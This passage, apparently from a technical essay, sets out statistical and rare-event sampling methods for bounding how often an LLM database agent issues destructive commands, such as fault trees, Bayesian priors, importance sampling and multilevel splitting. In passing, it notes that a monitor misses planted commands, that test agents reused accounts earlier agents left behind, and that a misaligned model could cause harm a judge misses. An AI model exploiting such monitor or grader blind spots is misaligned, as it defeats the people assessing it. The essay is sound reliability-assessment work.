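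Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this problem for claims about future operation. An assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into bands and states how likely each band is. Salako and Muhammad then find the lowest chance of completing the next m demands without failure that any prior consistent with those statements would give.

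Suppose the company uses three bands, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and the agent has failed once. One prior that fits places all of the lowest band's probability on a failure rate of exactly zero and all the rest on a rate of 1 in 10,000. The failure rules out zero, which leaves all the probability on 1 in 10,000, and no number of later successes can change that. The chance of completing the next 1,000 tasks without failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so the company could never claim 95% with these beliefs. Without that failure, the worst-case chance would have risen towards 99.9% as the agent completed more tasks successfully.

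With only two bands, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance to zero. The prior that produces this result puts the lower band's weight on perfection and the upper band's weight arbitrarily close to certain failure. Salako and Muhammad argue that this is not too conservative, because the assessor's beliefs allow that possibility. But nobody who had watched an agent complete thousands of tasks would think that it almost always fails. The zero is therefore more useful as a sign that the assessor has left out a belief than as an estimate of the agent's reliability.

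They also calculate how much more testing a cautious analysis requires. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure give a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. If they keep only the probability that this prior puts in each of three bands and otherwise assume the worst case, the requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on where one band boundary lies. Most of the apparent strength of the first result therefore came from the detailed shape of the uniform prior, which people usually choose for convenience.

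After a failure, a developer may want to fix the fault and restart the count at zero. Salako and Muhammad cite Littlewood and Wright's earlier result that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. In the example with the uniform prior, this raises the total from 4,602 demands to 9,229. This approach suits the database agent because a new line in its prompt might prevent the failure that testers saw but could also cause others.

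### Different classes of task

The 0.10% bound on A depends on the test tickets having the same mix of types as the tickets in use. With the shares from the previous section, the 3,000 tickets would include 2,250 lookups, 600 single corrections and 150 bulk changes. If the company instead tested 1,000 of each and saw no failures, the bound on P(A) would rise to about 0.22%, because lookups make up 75% of the work and could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3% after 1,000 tests without a failure.

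Matching the mix leaves little evidence about the rarer classes. The company worries most about bulk changes, but the 150 clean tests of that class only give an upper bound of 2.0% on its failure probability. The other 2,850 tests may also provide some evidence about bulk changes, since the same model handles all three classes, but it is hard to know how much.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes HIP-LLM, a method for sharing evidence between classes. It groups related classes into a domain. Each class has its own success probability, but all classes in a domain share a prior with two parameters: the average success probability and how closely the classes cluster around it. Results from one class update both parameters and so affect the estimates for the others. The estimate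 for a class with many tests depends mainly on its own results, while the estimate for a class with few tests moves towards the domain average. The method then combines the class estimates using each class's share of the operational profile.

HIP-LLM also replaces the single prior with a set of priors. An assessor who thinks that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, with confidence worth 30 to 100 observations, can enter both ranges. The method calculates the posterior for the priors in the set and reports the lowest and highest results. In the simplest case of a single class, a set running from the Jeffreys to the uniform prior would give the database agent's P(A) as 0.017% to 0.033%.

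The set needs to be chosen carefully. To express the 80% to 90% belief, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let one parameter range from 8 to 18 and another from 2 to 4. The average is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two. Their set includes every combination of these values, and 8 with 4 gives an average of 67%, so an assessor who copied these settings would be using a wider range of beliefs than intended.

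Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the method on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using two sets of coding problems and two of reading questions. The models failed on between 9% and 58% of the items in each set, so the experiments do not show how the method performs when failures are rare. The method also assumes that each task begins in a fresh session. They exclude agentic workflows, in which memory or tools can make one task's outcome depend on another's. The database agent might meet this condition in testing, where the company restores the database and clears the agent's memory before each ticket, but it probably would not in use.

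Sharing evidence could also mislead the company. In the invented figures of the previous section, bulk changes fail 75 times as often as lookups. If the prior assumed the classes were similar, thousands of clean lookups would make bulk changes look safe. The ranges should therefore allow for large differences between classes, although the clean lookups then do little to tighten the 2.0% bound.

### Repeated runs and related runs

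Good test tickets take time to write, so the company might write 300 and run the agent on each ten times. This also makes 3,000 runs, but they provide much less information than runs on 3,000 separate tickets. If a ticket's wording never triggers the fault, all ten runs on it will succeed, and the last nine add almost no information.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts:

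variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / runs per task) / number of tasks

Variance arises between tasks because some are harder than others, and within tasks because the agent's randomness makes runs on the same task turn out differently. More runs per task reduce only the within-task variance, while more tasks reduce both.

In one numerical example, 20 tasks with 20 runs each give an average success rate of 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while grouping them by task gives 7.3 points. The 400 runs therefore estimate the success rate about as precisely as 47 independent runs would.

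Survey statisticians use an equivalent formula:

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how alike runs on the same ticket are. When failures are rare, it is roughly the chance that a second run fails on a ticket where the first one failed. At a correlation of 0.5, the company's 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000/5.5, or about 545, independent runs. With no failures, the bound is then about 0.55% instead of 0.10%. This is an approximation because the formula comes from variances. If each ticket either never fails or fails half the time, an exact calculation gives 0.50%, so the approximate bound is slightly high in that case.

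More repetition would hardly help. At this correlation, 300 tickets can't provide more information than 600 independent runs, however many times the company runs each ticket.

A clean test also gives no estimate of the correlation, because all the outcomes are the same. The company could borrow a figure from a similar test that did produce failures. Without one, it would be safest to count each ticket once, which gives a bound of 1.0%. Milletarì and Kundu similarly point out that if every run on a single task succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but this does not show that the agent will always succeed.

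Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two versions of an agent. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model before and after further training on 104 banking-support tasks, and its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Each average had a standard error of at least 3 points, but the standard error of the difference was only 1.2 points because both versions faced the same easy and hard tasks. The company could use the same approach to check whether an update made the agent worse, though this would not tighten the bound on P(A).

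Separate tickets can also be related. Fifty tickets written from one template resemble fifty runs of one ticket. Runs can also affect each other directly, as in the AI Security Institute's July tests, where agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor express doubt that tests are independent. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. If this is 1, the tests in a sequence either all succeed or all fail, so a sequence without failures counts as one success, however long it is. The assessor states a probability that outcomes cluster, and the method again takes the worst case. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, since software may pass a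 long test even when its failure probability is unacceptably high.

### How much testing can show

The zero-failure formula gives the amount of testing needed to support any target failure probability. The last column of the table uses the company's traffic of one million tickets a year.

| Upper bound to show with 95% confidence | Failure-free tests | Time to receive that many tickets |
|---|---|---|
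| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,000 years |

The company could run tests in parallel to avoid waiting that long. At a hypothetical price of ten cents a run, 300,000 tests would cost $30,000 and three billion would cost $300 million. Finding three billion different, realistic tickets would be harder, and generating them from a few thousand real ones would bring back the problem of related runs. Sampling methods that concentrate on likely failures can reduce the number of tests, but they require some knowledge of where those failures are.

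Software engineers debated this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because it would take an impractical amount of testing. They found that reliability growth models, which predict future reliability from how failures become rarer as developers fix faults, also need too much testing.

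The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system fails only if the versions fail together. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 demands, they fail together once in ten billion. However, the engineers would have to show that the failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot show this at such low probabilities.

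Their objection also applies to the AND gate between the agent and its monitor. P(M) is a conditional probability, so the tree does not assume independence, but the company measured it on commands that its testers had written. The agent issued no such commands unprompted in 3,000 tasks, so the testers had none on which to measure P(M). The agent's own mistakes may look more like legitimate work than the planted commands do, in which case the true P(M) would be higher than the measured value.

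Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that dependability requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour or per cycle had directly prompted the earlier paper. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

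A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior has the same problem. After k successes and no failures, it gives a chance of (k + 1)/(k + m + 1) that the next m tasks also succeed. After 3,000 clean tasks, the database agent has about an even chance of completing another 3,000 without failure and a 0.3% chance of completing a year's workload of a million. A more favourable prior would improve these odds without any new test evidence. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that for very high targets the stated beliefs strongly influence the result, so the assessor has to justify them.

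One reply is that many targets are less extreme. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Individual events in a fault tree are promising candidates because none has to be as rare as the accident itself. Showing that P(A) meets a target of 1 in 100,000 takes a lot of testing but is feasible, while testing the whole system to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million tasks.

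Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give another reply. They start from the way aviation authorities certify software, which relies mostly on reviewing requirements and code. They suggest that this work gives assessors some probability, P₀, that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If q is the failure probability of software that does have such faults, the chance of surviving n demands is:

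P₀ + (1 − P₀) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows. An assessor who is 99% sure the software is free of faults can claim at least a 99% chance of survival over a whole fleet's lifetime, which no feasible test could show.

To guard against the remaining 1%, Rushby and colleagues use experience in service. Flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million. At the start, the authorities need confidence only in the first six months with a small fleet, and those months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger one. If assessors are 90% sure that the software has no faults, and it has already run without failure for a tenth of its total exposure, even the worst prior gives about a 93% chance that it will run without failure for the rest. Rushby and colleagues presented this as a theory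 to test, and said they did not yet know whether the numbers worked or whether certifiers would find them plausible.

The argument is hard to apply to the agent itself. Nobody can review a language model's weights as engineers review code, and it would not be credible to claim that no ticket could make the agent issue a destructive command. The monitor in the example has already missed six commands, so it is not free of faults. A simple database rule that blocks any deletion of more than one record is a better candidate, because an engineer could verify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence in a self-driving car could come from simple safety systems that do not use machine learning.

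Building confidence in stages also assumes that the system stays the same, or at least gets no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate what happens when a new version replaces one that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the whole record applies to it, and it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed from scratch.

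The assessor starts with different beliefs about the two versions, which explains the apparent paradox in the 80% case. The assessor was 90% confident that the first version met a very strict safety goal, but has only a comparison with the first version as evidence for the second. Whenever the company replaces the model behind its agent, it would therefore need direct evidence about the new model as well as the old model's record.

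## Sampling methods for failures too rare to observe

Showing that a failure probability is below 1 in 10 million takes 30 million tests without a failure if the tests are drawn in the same proportions as real demands. An analyst who knows something about where the failures are can test those cases more often and then correct the estimate for the imbalance. For some artificial events, this reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of thousands. But the estimate can omit a kind of failure the analyst never finds, with no sign that it is missing.

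### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The database agent could fail rarely for two reasons. One ticket in 10,000 might have wording that makes the agent issue a destructive command every time. In the formula Σ P(x) × F(x), P(x) is then small for the inputs that fail. Or every ticket might carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of a destructive command because the agent chooses its words partly at random, in which case F(x) is small for every input. P(A) is the same in both cases.

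Small values of F(x) are common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without using jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The elicitation probability is the chance that a model's sampled answer to a fixed input shows a given behaviour. A single answer per request cannot distinguish an elicitation probability of zero from one of 1 in 1,000.

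Elicitation probabilities also vary enormously between inputs with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request. For one request, the worst paraphrase raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about 1 in a million to 19%. A full estimate of P(A) therefore has to cover both sources of rarity, but most of the methods below handle only one.

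### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means drawing test cases from a distribution that is rich in failures, called the proposal, and reweighting the results to the original distribution. If P(x) is the probability of input x in real use and Q(x) its probability under the proposal, the estimate from n runs is:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it did not. If the proposal draws an input 50 times as often as it really occurs, each run on that input gets a weight of 1/50. On average the estimate equals the true probability, as long as Q(x) is above zero for every input that can cause a failure.

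Suppose that 1% of inputs fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, so the true failure probability is 0.1%. With ordinary sampling, an analyst needs about 100,000 runs to get a standard error of a tenth of the true value. Now suppose the analyst draws the failing class half the time. Its weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the average is still 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001. The variance per run, however, drops from 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999 to:

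0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02² − 0.001² = 0.000019

That is about 53 times smaller, so 1,900 runs are as precise as 100,000 ordinary ones.

The reduction in the number of runs depends on how concentrated the failures are. In the invented ticket classes from earlier, bulk changes were 5% of tickets and caused 75% of failures. Drawing them half the time would cut the number of runs only 1.8-fold, because the other quarter of the failures is spread over the other 95% of tickets, and the weight on each of those tickets rises to 1.9. The best possible split between the three classes would cut the number of runs only 2.2-fold. For a larger reduction, the company would have to find a much narrower group of tickets that accounts for most of the failures.

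The analyst may also be unaware of a class of inputs that fail half the time. If this class makes up 0.1% of inputs and is hidden among the supposedly safe ones, the true failure probability is 0.15%. In 1,900 runs from the same proposal, the analyst has a 62% chance of seeing no failure from the hidden class. The estimate then centres on 0.1%, with a small standard error and no sign of a problem. If one such failure does appear, its weight of 1.98 roughly doubles the estimate. A proposal that avoided the hidden class more strongly would make these failures rarer in the sample and give each one a larger weight. If the proposal never drew the class, more runs would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

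A common precaution is defensive sampling, in which the analyst draws a fixed share of cases from the original distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so one unexpected failure can't dominate the estimate. The hidden class still appears at only a tenth of its natural rate, or slightly more.

Importance sampling therefore does little to tighten an upper bound. In the example, about 950 of the 1,900 runs came from the supposedly safe inputs, and if none failed, the zero-failure formula bounds the failure rate there at 0.31%. Failures the analyst hasn't found could be three times as common as the ones in the estimate. A company that reports the 0.1% estimate with its small standard error is assuming that its search was complete.

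### Searching for inputs that fail

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define the problem for language models and call it low-probability estimation. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and always took the model's most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so only the input was random. They estimated the probability that a random input would make the model output a particular token, using tokens for which the true probability was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times per token, too few for ordinary sampling to reliably produce the token. To establish the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words.

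They compared four methods. Two used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produce the target token:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling treats each position in the input separately. It uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output, to make helpful tokens more probable at each position.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time where the target token scores highly. It can pick up combinations of tokens that matter only together.

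The other two methods, called activation extrapolation, don't need an input that causes the failure. Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the model's internal values, or activations, on n ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts. It pairs every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial cases from n runs. The second method, a simpler baseline, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

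Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method, while fitting a bell curve was barely better than a constant estimate. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treated positions separately did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to more complicated interactions between tokens. They remained interested in extrapolation because finding an input that produces a given output can be infeasible even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of a cryptographic hash function, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of that output's probability.

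The events were single tokens, and the tokens in each input were independent. Neither is true of real tickets. A company could avoid writing down P(x) for free text by using templates with blanks, for which the probabilities are easy to state. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with school maths problems. They varied the names and numbers in nine templates to produce about 100,000 versions of each, and counted a failure when the majority vote of several answers from the same model was wrong.

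They found the failures by the cross-entropy method, which learns a proposal in rounds:

1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems, run the model and keep the ones it got wrong.
3. For each blank, work out what share of the failures had each value, weighting each failure by P/Q so that the current proposal doesn't distort the shares.
4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares, and repeat for ten rounds.
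5. Mix in 10% to 50% of the original distribution as a defence, draw the final sample and apply the importance-sampling formula.

The method works when failures share a feature, as many did. On a juggling template, about 82% of failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong, and 81% of its failures on that template involved the value 35.

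The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on that template. No other pair of model and template saved more than about 17-fold, and several saved almost nothing. The 156-fold figure also depended on taking a majority vote of 16 answers. With eight votes the saving was about threefold, and with four there was almost none. Voting removes the model's occasional errors and leaves the ones it makes nearly every time, which are easier for the sampling to target. An agent that issues a database command normally acts on a single answer, so the smaller savings are probably a better guide to what sampling would save there.

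"Five nines" means 99.999% success, or one failure in 100,000. Most of the failure rates Kim and colleagues estimated were ten to a hundred times higher, around 0.01% to 0.1%. For some pairs, the models never failed in a million problems, so they could only report an ordinary upper bound of 0.00053%. The cross-entropy method in this form cannot update its proposal distribution until a failure appears. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, even a batch of 100,000 problems has a 37% chance of containing no failures.

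The results are still useful to someone with a fault tree. On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 0.0254%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would not show. The learned proposal also identifies the values that cause failures. The company with the database agent could write templates such as "merge the duplicate accounts of {customer} created before {date}" and fill the blanks at the frequencies in its ticket history. If it found that most failures involved one date format, it could fix that fault and estimate the rate again. The estimate would cover only tickets that fit the templates.

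### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting is a way to reach a failure that never appears in the first batch. It breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger conditional ones, over a series of nested events that lead to the failure:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

An analyst can estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure by splitting the path to it into six levels, each with a 10% chance of being reached from the one before. This requires a score for how near each case came to failing. The analyst starts with a batch of random cases and keeps the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score kept is the first level. The analyst then copies the kept cases to refill the batch and varies the copies at random, rejecting any change that drops a copy below that level. Repeating this with each new batch raises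 the level until it reaches failure. If the copies behaved independently, about 5,400 cases at each of the six levels would give a standard error of 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million cases for the same precision. Copies of the same case resemble one another, so the true error is larger.

For the database agent, the score might be the number of records outside the ticket's scope that the agent's draft command would change. This score could work for an agent that fails by gradually widening its commands, but it would work badly for one that misreads a ticket and deletes a whole table in its first command. Runs leading to that deletion would have low scores until the last moment, so the analyst would discard nearly all of them at the early levels and probably get an estimate that was too low.

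Webb and colleagues used the method on image classifiers in 2019. It suits images because a small change to the pixels usually makes a small change to the score. Changing one word of a text can change the score a lot, so Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, vary the model's activations instead of its input. Their score is how far the target token is ahead of or behind the best other token. They tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models and tokens.

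Moving to activations requires assuming a probability distribution for them. Parulekar and Liu fit one to the activations from ordinary inputs and draw the copies from it, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the fit, especially in the tail, where there are hardly any data. They attribute some severe underestimates on strings of hexadecimal characters to a mismatch between the fitted and actual distributions.

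### Scoring an estimate of zero

The input searches had a different weakness on the same tokens. For the rarest ones they often found no input that worked and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Besides removing cut sets from a fault tree, a zero breaks the scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used to compare methods, the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate e, the loss is:

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

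An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. An estimate of zero scores infinity. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite scores by fitting a curve to each method's outputs, which raised the zeros slightly. Parulekar and Liu point out that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody has when estimating a real risk.

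Their replacement, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, adds up the error between the truth and the estimate with a penalty that grows towards zero:

loss = ∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When α is about 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has about the same loss as one ten times too high. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. Whatever the settings, the true probability has the lowest loss, so there is no advantage in distorting a method's best estimate.

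The best-performing method depended on α. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, splitting outperformed every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the recombination method performed best because its estimates tended to be too high. An analyst assessing a dangerous event might reasonably prefer overestimates, but a method that tends to overestimate on small models may not do so on another model, and its estimates are not upper bounds at any stated confidence level.

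### Searching for rare outputs on a fixed input

When the input is fixed and failure depends on rare random choices by the agent, the proposal has to be another model that gives the same kinds of answer but fails more often. Each output then has the weight P(output)/Q(output), where P is the output's probability under the original model and Q is its probability under the proposal. Language models write one token at a time, so the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the proposal makes each of 50 tokens 10% less probable than the original does, the weight is 1/0.9⁵⁰, or about 194.

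Angell and colleagues build the altered model by steering. They subtract the model's average activations on safe examples from its average on harmful ones, then add the difference to its activations as it generates text. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they either blend the steered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, which makes the probability ratio exactly 1 for every later token. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs, whereas ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary outputs per request, so their estimates of much smaller probabilities, including the one in a million for Phi-4, have not been independently confirmed.

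Steering in this way requires examples of the bad behaviour, which may themselves be too rare to collect. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, remove that requirement by training the altered model. Their analysis starts from the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, for each output drawn:

relative variance = (1 − r)/r + D/r

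Here r is the share of the altered model's outputs that show the event. D measures how unevenly the altered model has raised the probabilities of the different ways the event can happen, and is zero if it has raised them all by the same factor. In the example with the failing class, r was 0.05 and D was zero, which gives 19. Ordinary sampling, with r at 0.001, gives 999, and the ratio of the two numbers is the 53-fold saving. A good proposal has to raise r without raising D, but training a model hard to produce an event tends to make it repeat the one or two easiest ways, which raises D.

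Iterative Unalignment trains a copy of the model as follows:

1. Generate 128 outputs from the current copy.
2. Calculate a surrogate, a signal that rises as the copy gets closer to producing the event. For the event "this word appears", the surrogate is the average log-probability of the word at each step, which gives the training a direction even if the word never appears.
3. Calculate a penalty for how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's.
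4. Adjust the copy's weights to raise the surrogate minus the penalty.
5. Check how uneven the importance weights are. If they are too uneven, strengthen the penalty for the next round, and otherwise relax it.
6. After 300 rounds, stop training, generate fresh outputs and apply the importance-sampling formula.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 events, with probabilities down to 1 in a billion, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of one particular word in up to 50 tokens of text. They chose such events because they could calculate the true probability without ever seeing the word. The model assigns the word a probability at every step, so adding up the chances that it first appears at each step, then averaging over many ordinary outputs, gives the answer to within about 1%.

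They measured accuracy by the quantile log error, which is how many factors of ten from the true value 95% of repeated estimates stay within. An error of 1 means that 95% of estimates are between a tenth of the true value and ten times it. The more common mean squared error can make a bad method look accurate here, because an underestimate can never be wrong by more than 100% and a few hundred repetitions may miss the occasional huge overestimate. By contrast, the quantile log error treats an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

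The table gives the number of GPT-2 Small outputs needed for an error of 1. The last column includes the compute used to train the copy.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary sampling | Iterative Unalignment | Saving in outputs | Saving in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in 50 tokens (average of ten words) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000× | 949× |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order, in 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |
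| The same three words in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196× | 11× |
| "the", "was", "and", in order, in 10 tokens | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.02× |

For the most common event, training the copy took far more computation than it saved, and ordinary sampling needed about one-sixtieth as much overall. The method is worthwhile when the event is very rare. The gains also shrank as the events became more complicated, and single words required more outputs on the larger model. Both trends are unfavorable for agents, whose failures are more complicated than three words and whose models are much larger than Gemma-2.

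With only 128 outputs after training, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2's rarest words were within a factor of about 15. Fault trees have long used estimates this imprecise, such as the one for the Space Shuttle's burst disk, which also had an error factor of 15.

Like the score in multilevel splitting, the surrogate can leave out some of the ways to fail, and training then steers the copy away from them. Including too much is safe, Yang and colleagues explain, because the final calculation ignores outputs that don't show the event. For the database agent, the log-probability of the word DELETE is an obvious surrogate, but the agent can also destroy data by overwriting it with an UPDATE command. A copy trained on DELETE might almost never produce these destructive updates, and the estimate would omit them. The check on the importance weights in step 5 would not reveal the omission, because it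 uses only outputs the copy has produced.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe a different method, which needs no altered model. The analyst cuts an output at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change using a score that favours rare values. Repeating this many times produces a chain of increasingly unusual outputs, and combining chains that favour rare values to different degrees recovers the original probabilities. They demonstrated the method on TinyStories, an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, by estimating how often it writes something very hard to read. Yang and colleagues ran the method on their single-word events with 38% more computing than their own method used. It estimated the more common events accurately but found no instances of events rarer than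 about 1 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues developed a rival method and tested only one kind of event, so their comparison may not hold for failures where a natural score exists.

### Obstacles to using these methods on agents

None of these experiments involved an agent with tools. The closest work is a formula for multi-turn conversations that Angell and colleagues propose but did not test. It multiplies the ratios for everything the model writes in every turn. The user's replies drop out of the weight as long as a simulated user responds in the same way to the original and altered models. The same would be true of replies from a database.

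The weight multiplies a factor for every token, so it can become extreme in long runs. Yang and colleagues tested outputs of at most 50 tokens, but an agent might write 5,000 in handling one ticket. If the altered model made each of those tokens 1% less probable, the run's weight would be about 7 × 10²¹, and it would outweigh all the other runs. Switching back to the original model after the first few tokens, as Angell and colleagues do, might help. The company could alter the agent only at the step where it writes a database command, although this would miss failures caused by a misreading much earlier in the run.

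Access is a more immediate problem, because most companies rent their models from a developer and never see the weights.

| Method | Source of rarity | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method (Kim and colleagues) | Inputs | Inputs with known probabilities; some failures to start from |
| Input searches (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | The model's gradients; inputs with known probabilities |
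| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Inputs | The model's activations; a score of nearness to failure |
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Outputs | The model's weights; examples of the failure |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Outputs | The model's weights; a surrogate that covers every way to fail |

Only the cross-entropy method works from the model's answers alone. Kim and colleagues used it on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google has not released. The last three methods need more than the model's answers, so a customer would have to rely on the developer to run them on the customer's own tasks and tools.

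Splitting a run into copies also requires an environment that the analyst can save and restore. For the database agent, this means restoring the database, the agent's memory and the ticket to the same point in the run, for thousands of copies. This is feasible in a test system. If the agent also sends emails or calls other companies' services, the analyst has to simulate those, and the estimate then applies to the simulation.

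Importance sampling also leaves the grader's errors in place. Reweighting preserves the average of the grader's scores, so importance sampling converges on the same inflated figure as ordinary sampling, only faster. Angell and colleagues list their reliance on a model as judge as a limitation, and add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge fails to detect.

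Finally, almost nobody can check an estimate for a realistic failure. Yang and colleagues calculate that measuring a probability of 1 in a billion to within 10% by ordinary sampling takes about 100 billion outputs. An event that rare would occur only about four times even in Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion inputs, so their reference values for such events are uncertain. Yang and colleagues could verify their results because they chose events whose probabilities can be calculated with a shortcut. No such shortcut exists for a failure like "the agent destroys data without authorisation".

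The company could still test a method on a milder event. This might be the agent drafting a command that touches a record outside the ticket. If that happens in about 1 of every 1,000 tasks, 100,000 ordinary runs would measure the rate to within about 10%, and would cost $10,000 at the earlier price of ten cents a run. A rare-event method that gave a very different rate would be unfit for rarer events. Agreement would be weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a surrogate or score that works for out-of-scope commands in general may miss the ones that destroy data.

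## Extrapolating from evaluation runs to more tasks and longer tasks

Unlike rare-event sampling, which makes failures common enough to count, extrapolation can work even when the tests contain no failures. The analyst measures how close the agent comes to failing in ordinary test runs, fits a trend, and extends it to more tasks, or longer ones, than the tests covered. Extrapolation is still needed when the tests simulate real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's simulation of deployment can't measure a behaviour's frequency precisely once the behaviour is rare enough.

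### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A query that has never produced a failure still has an elicitation probability, which might be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a set of queries rise predictably as the set grows. Their method extends that rise from a small evaluation set to a large deployment:

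1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a set of 1,000 queries, about 1 query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about 1 in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
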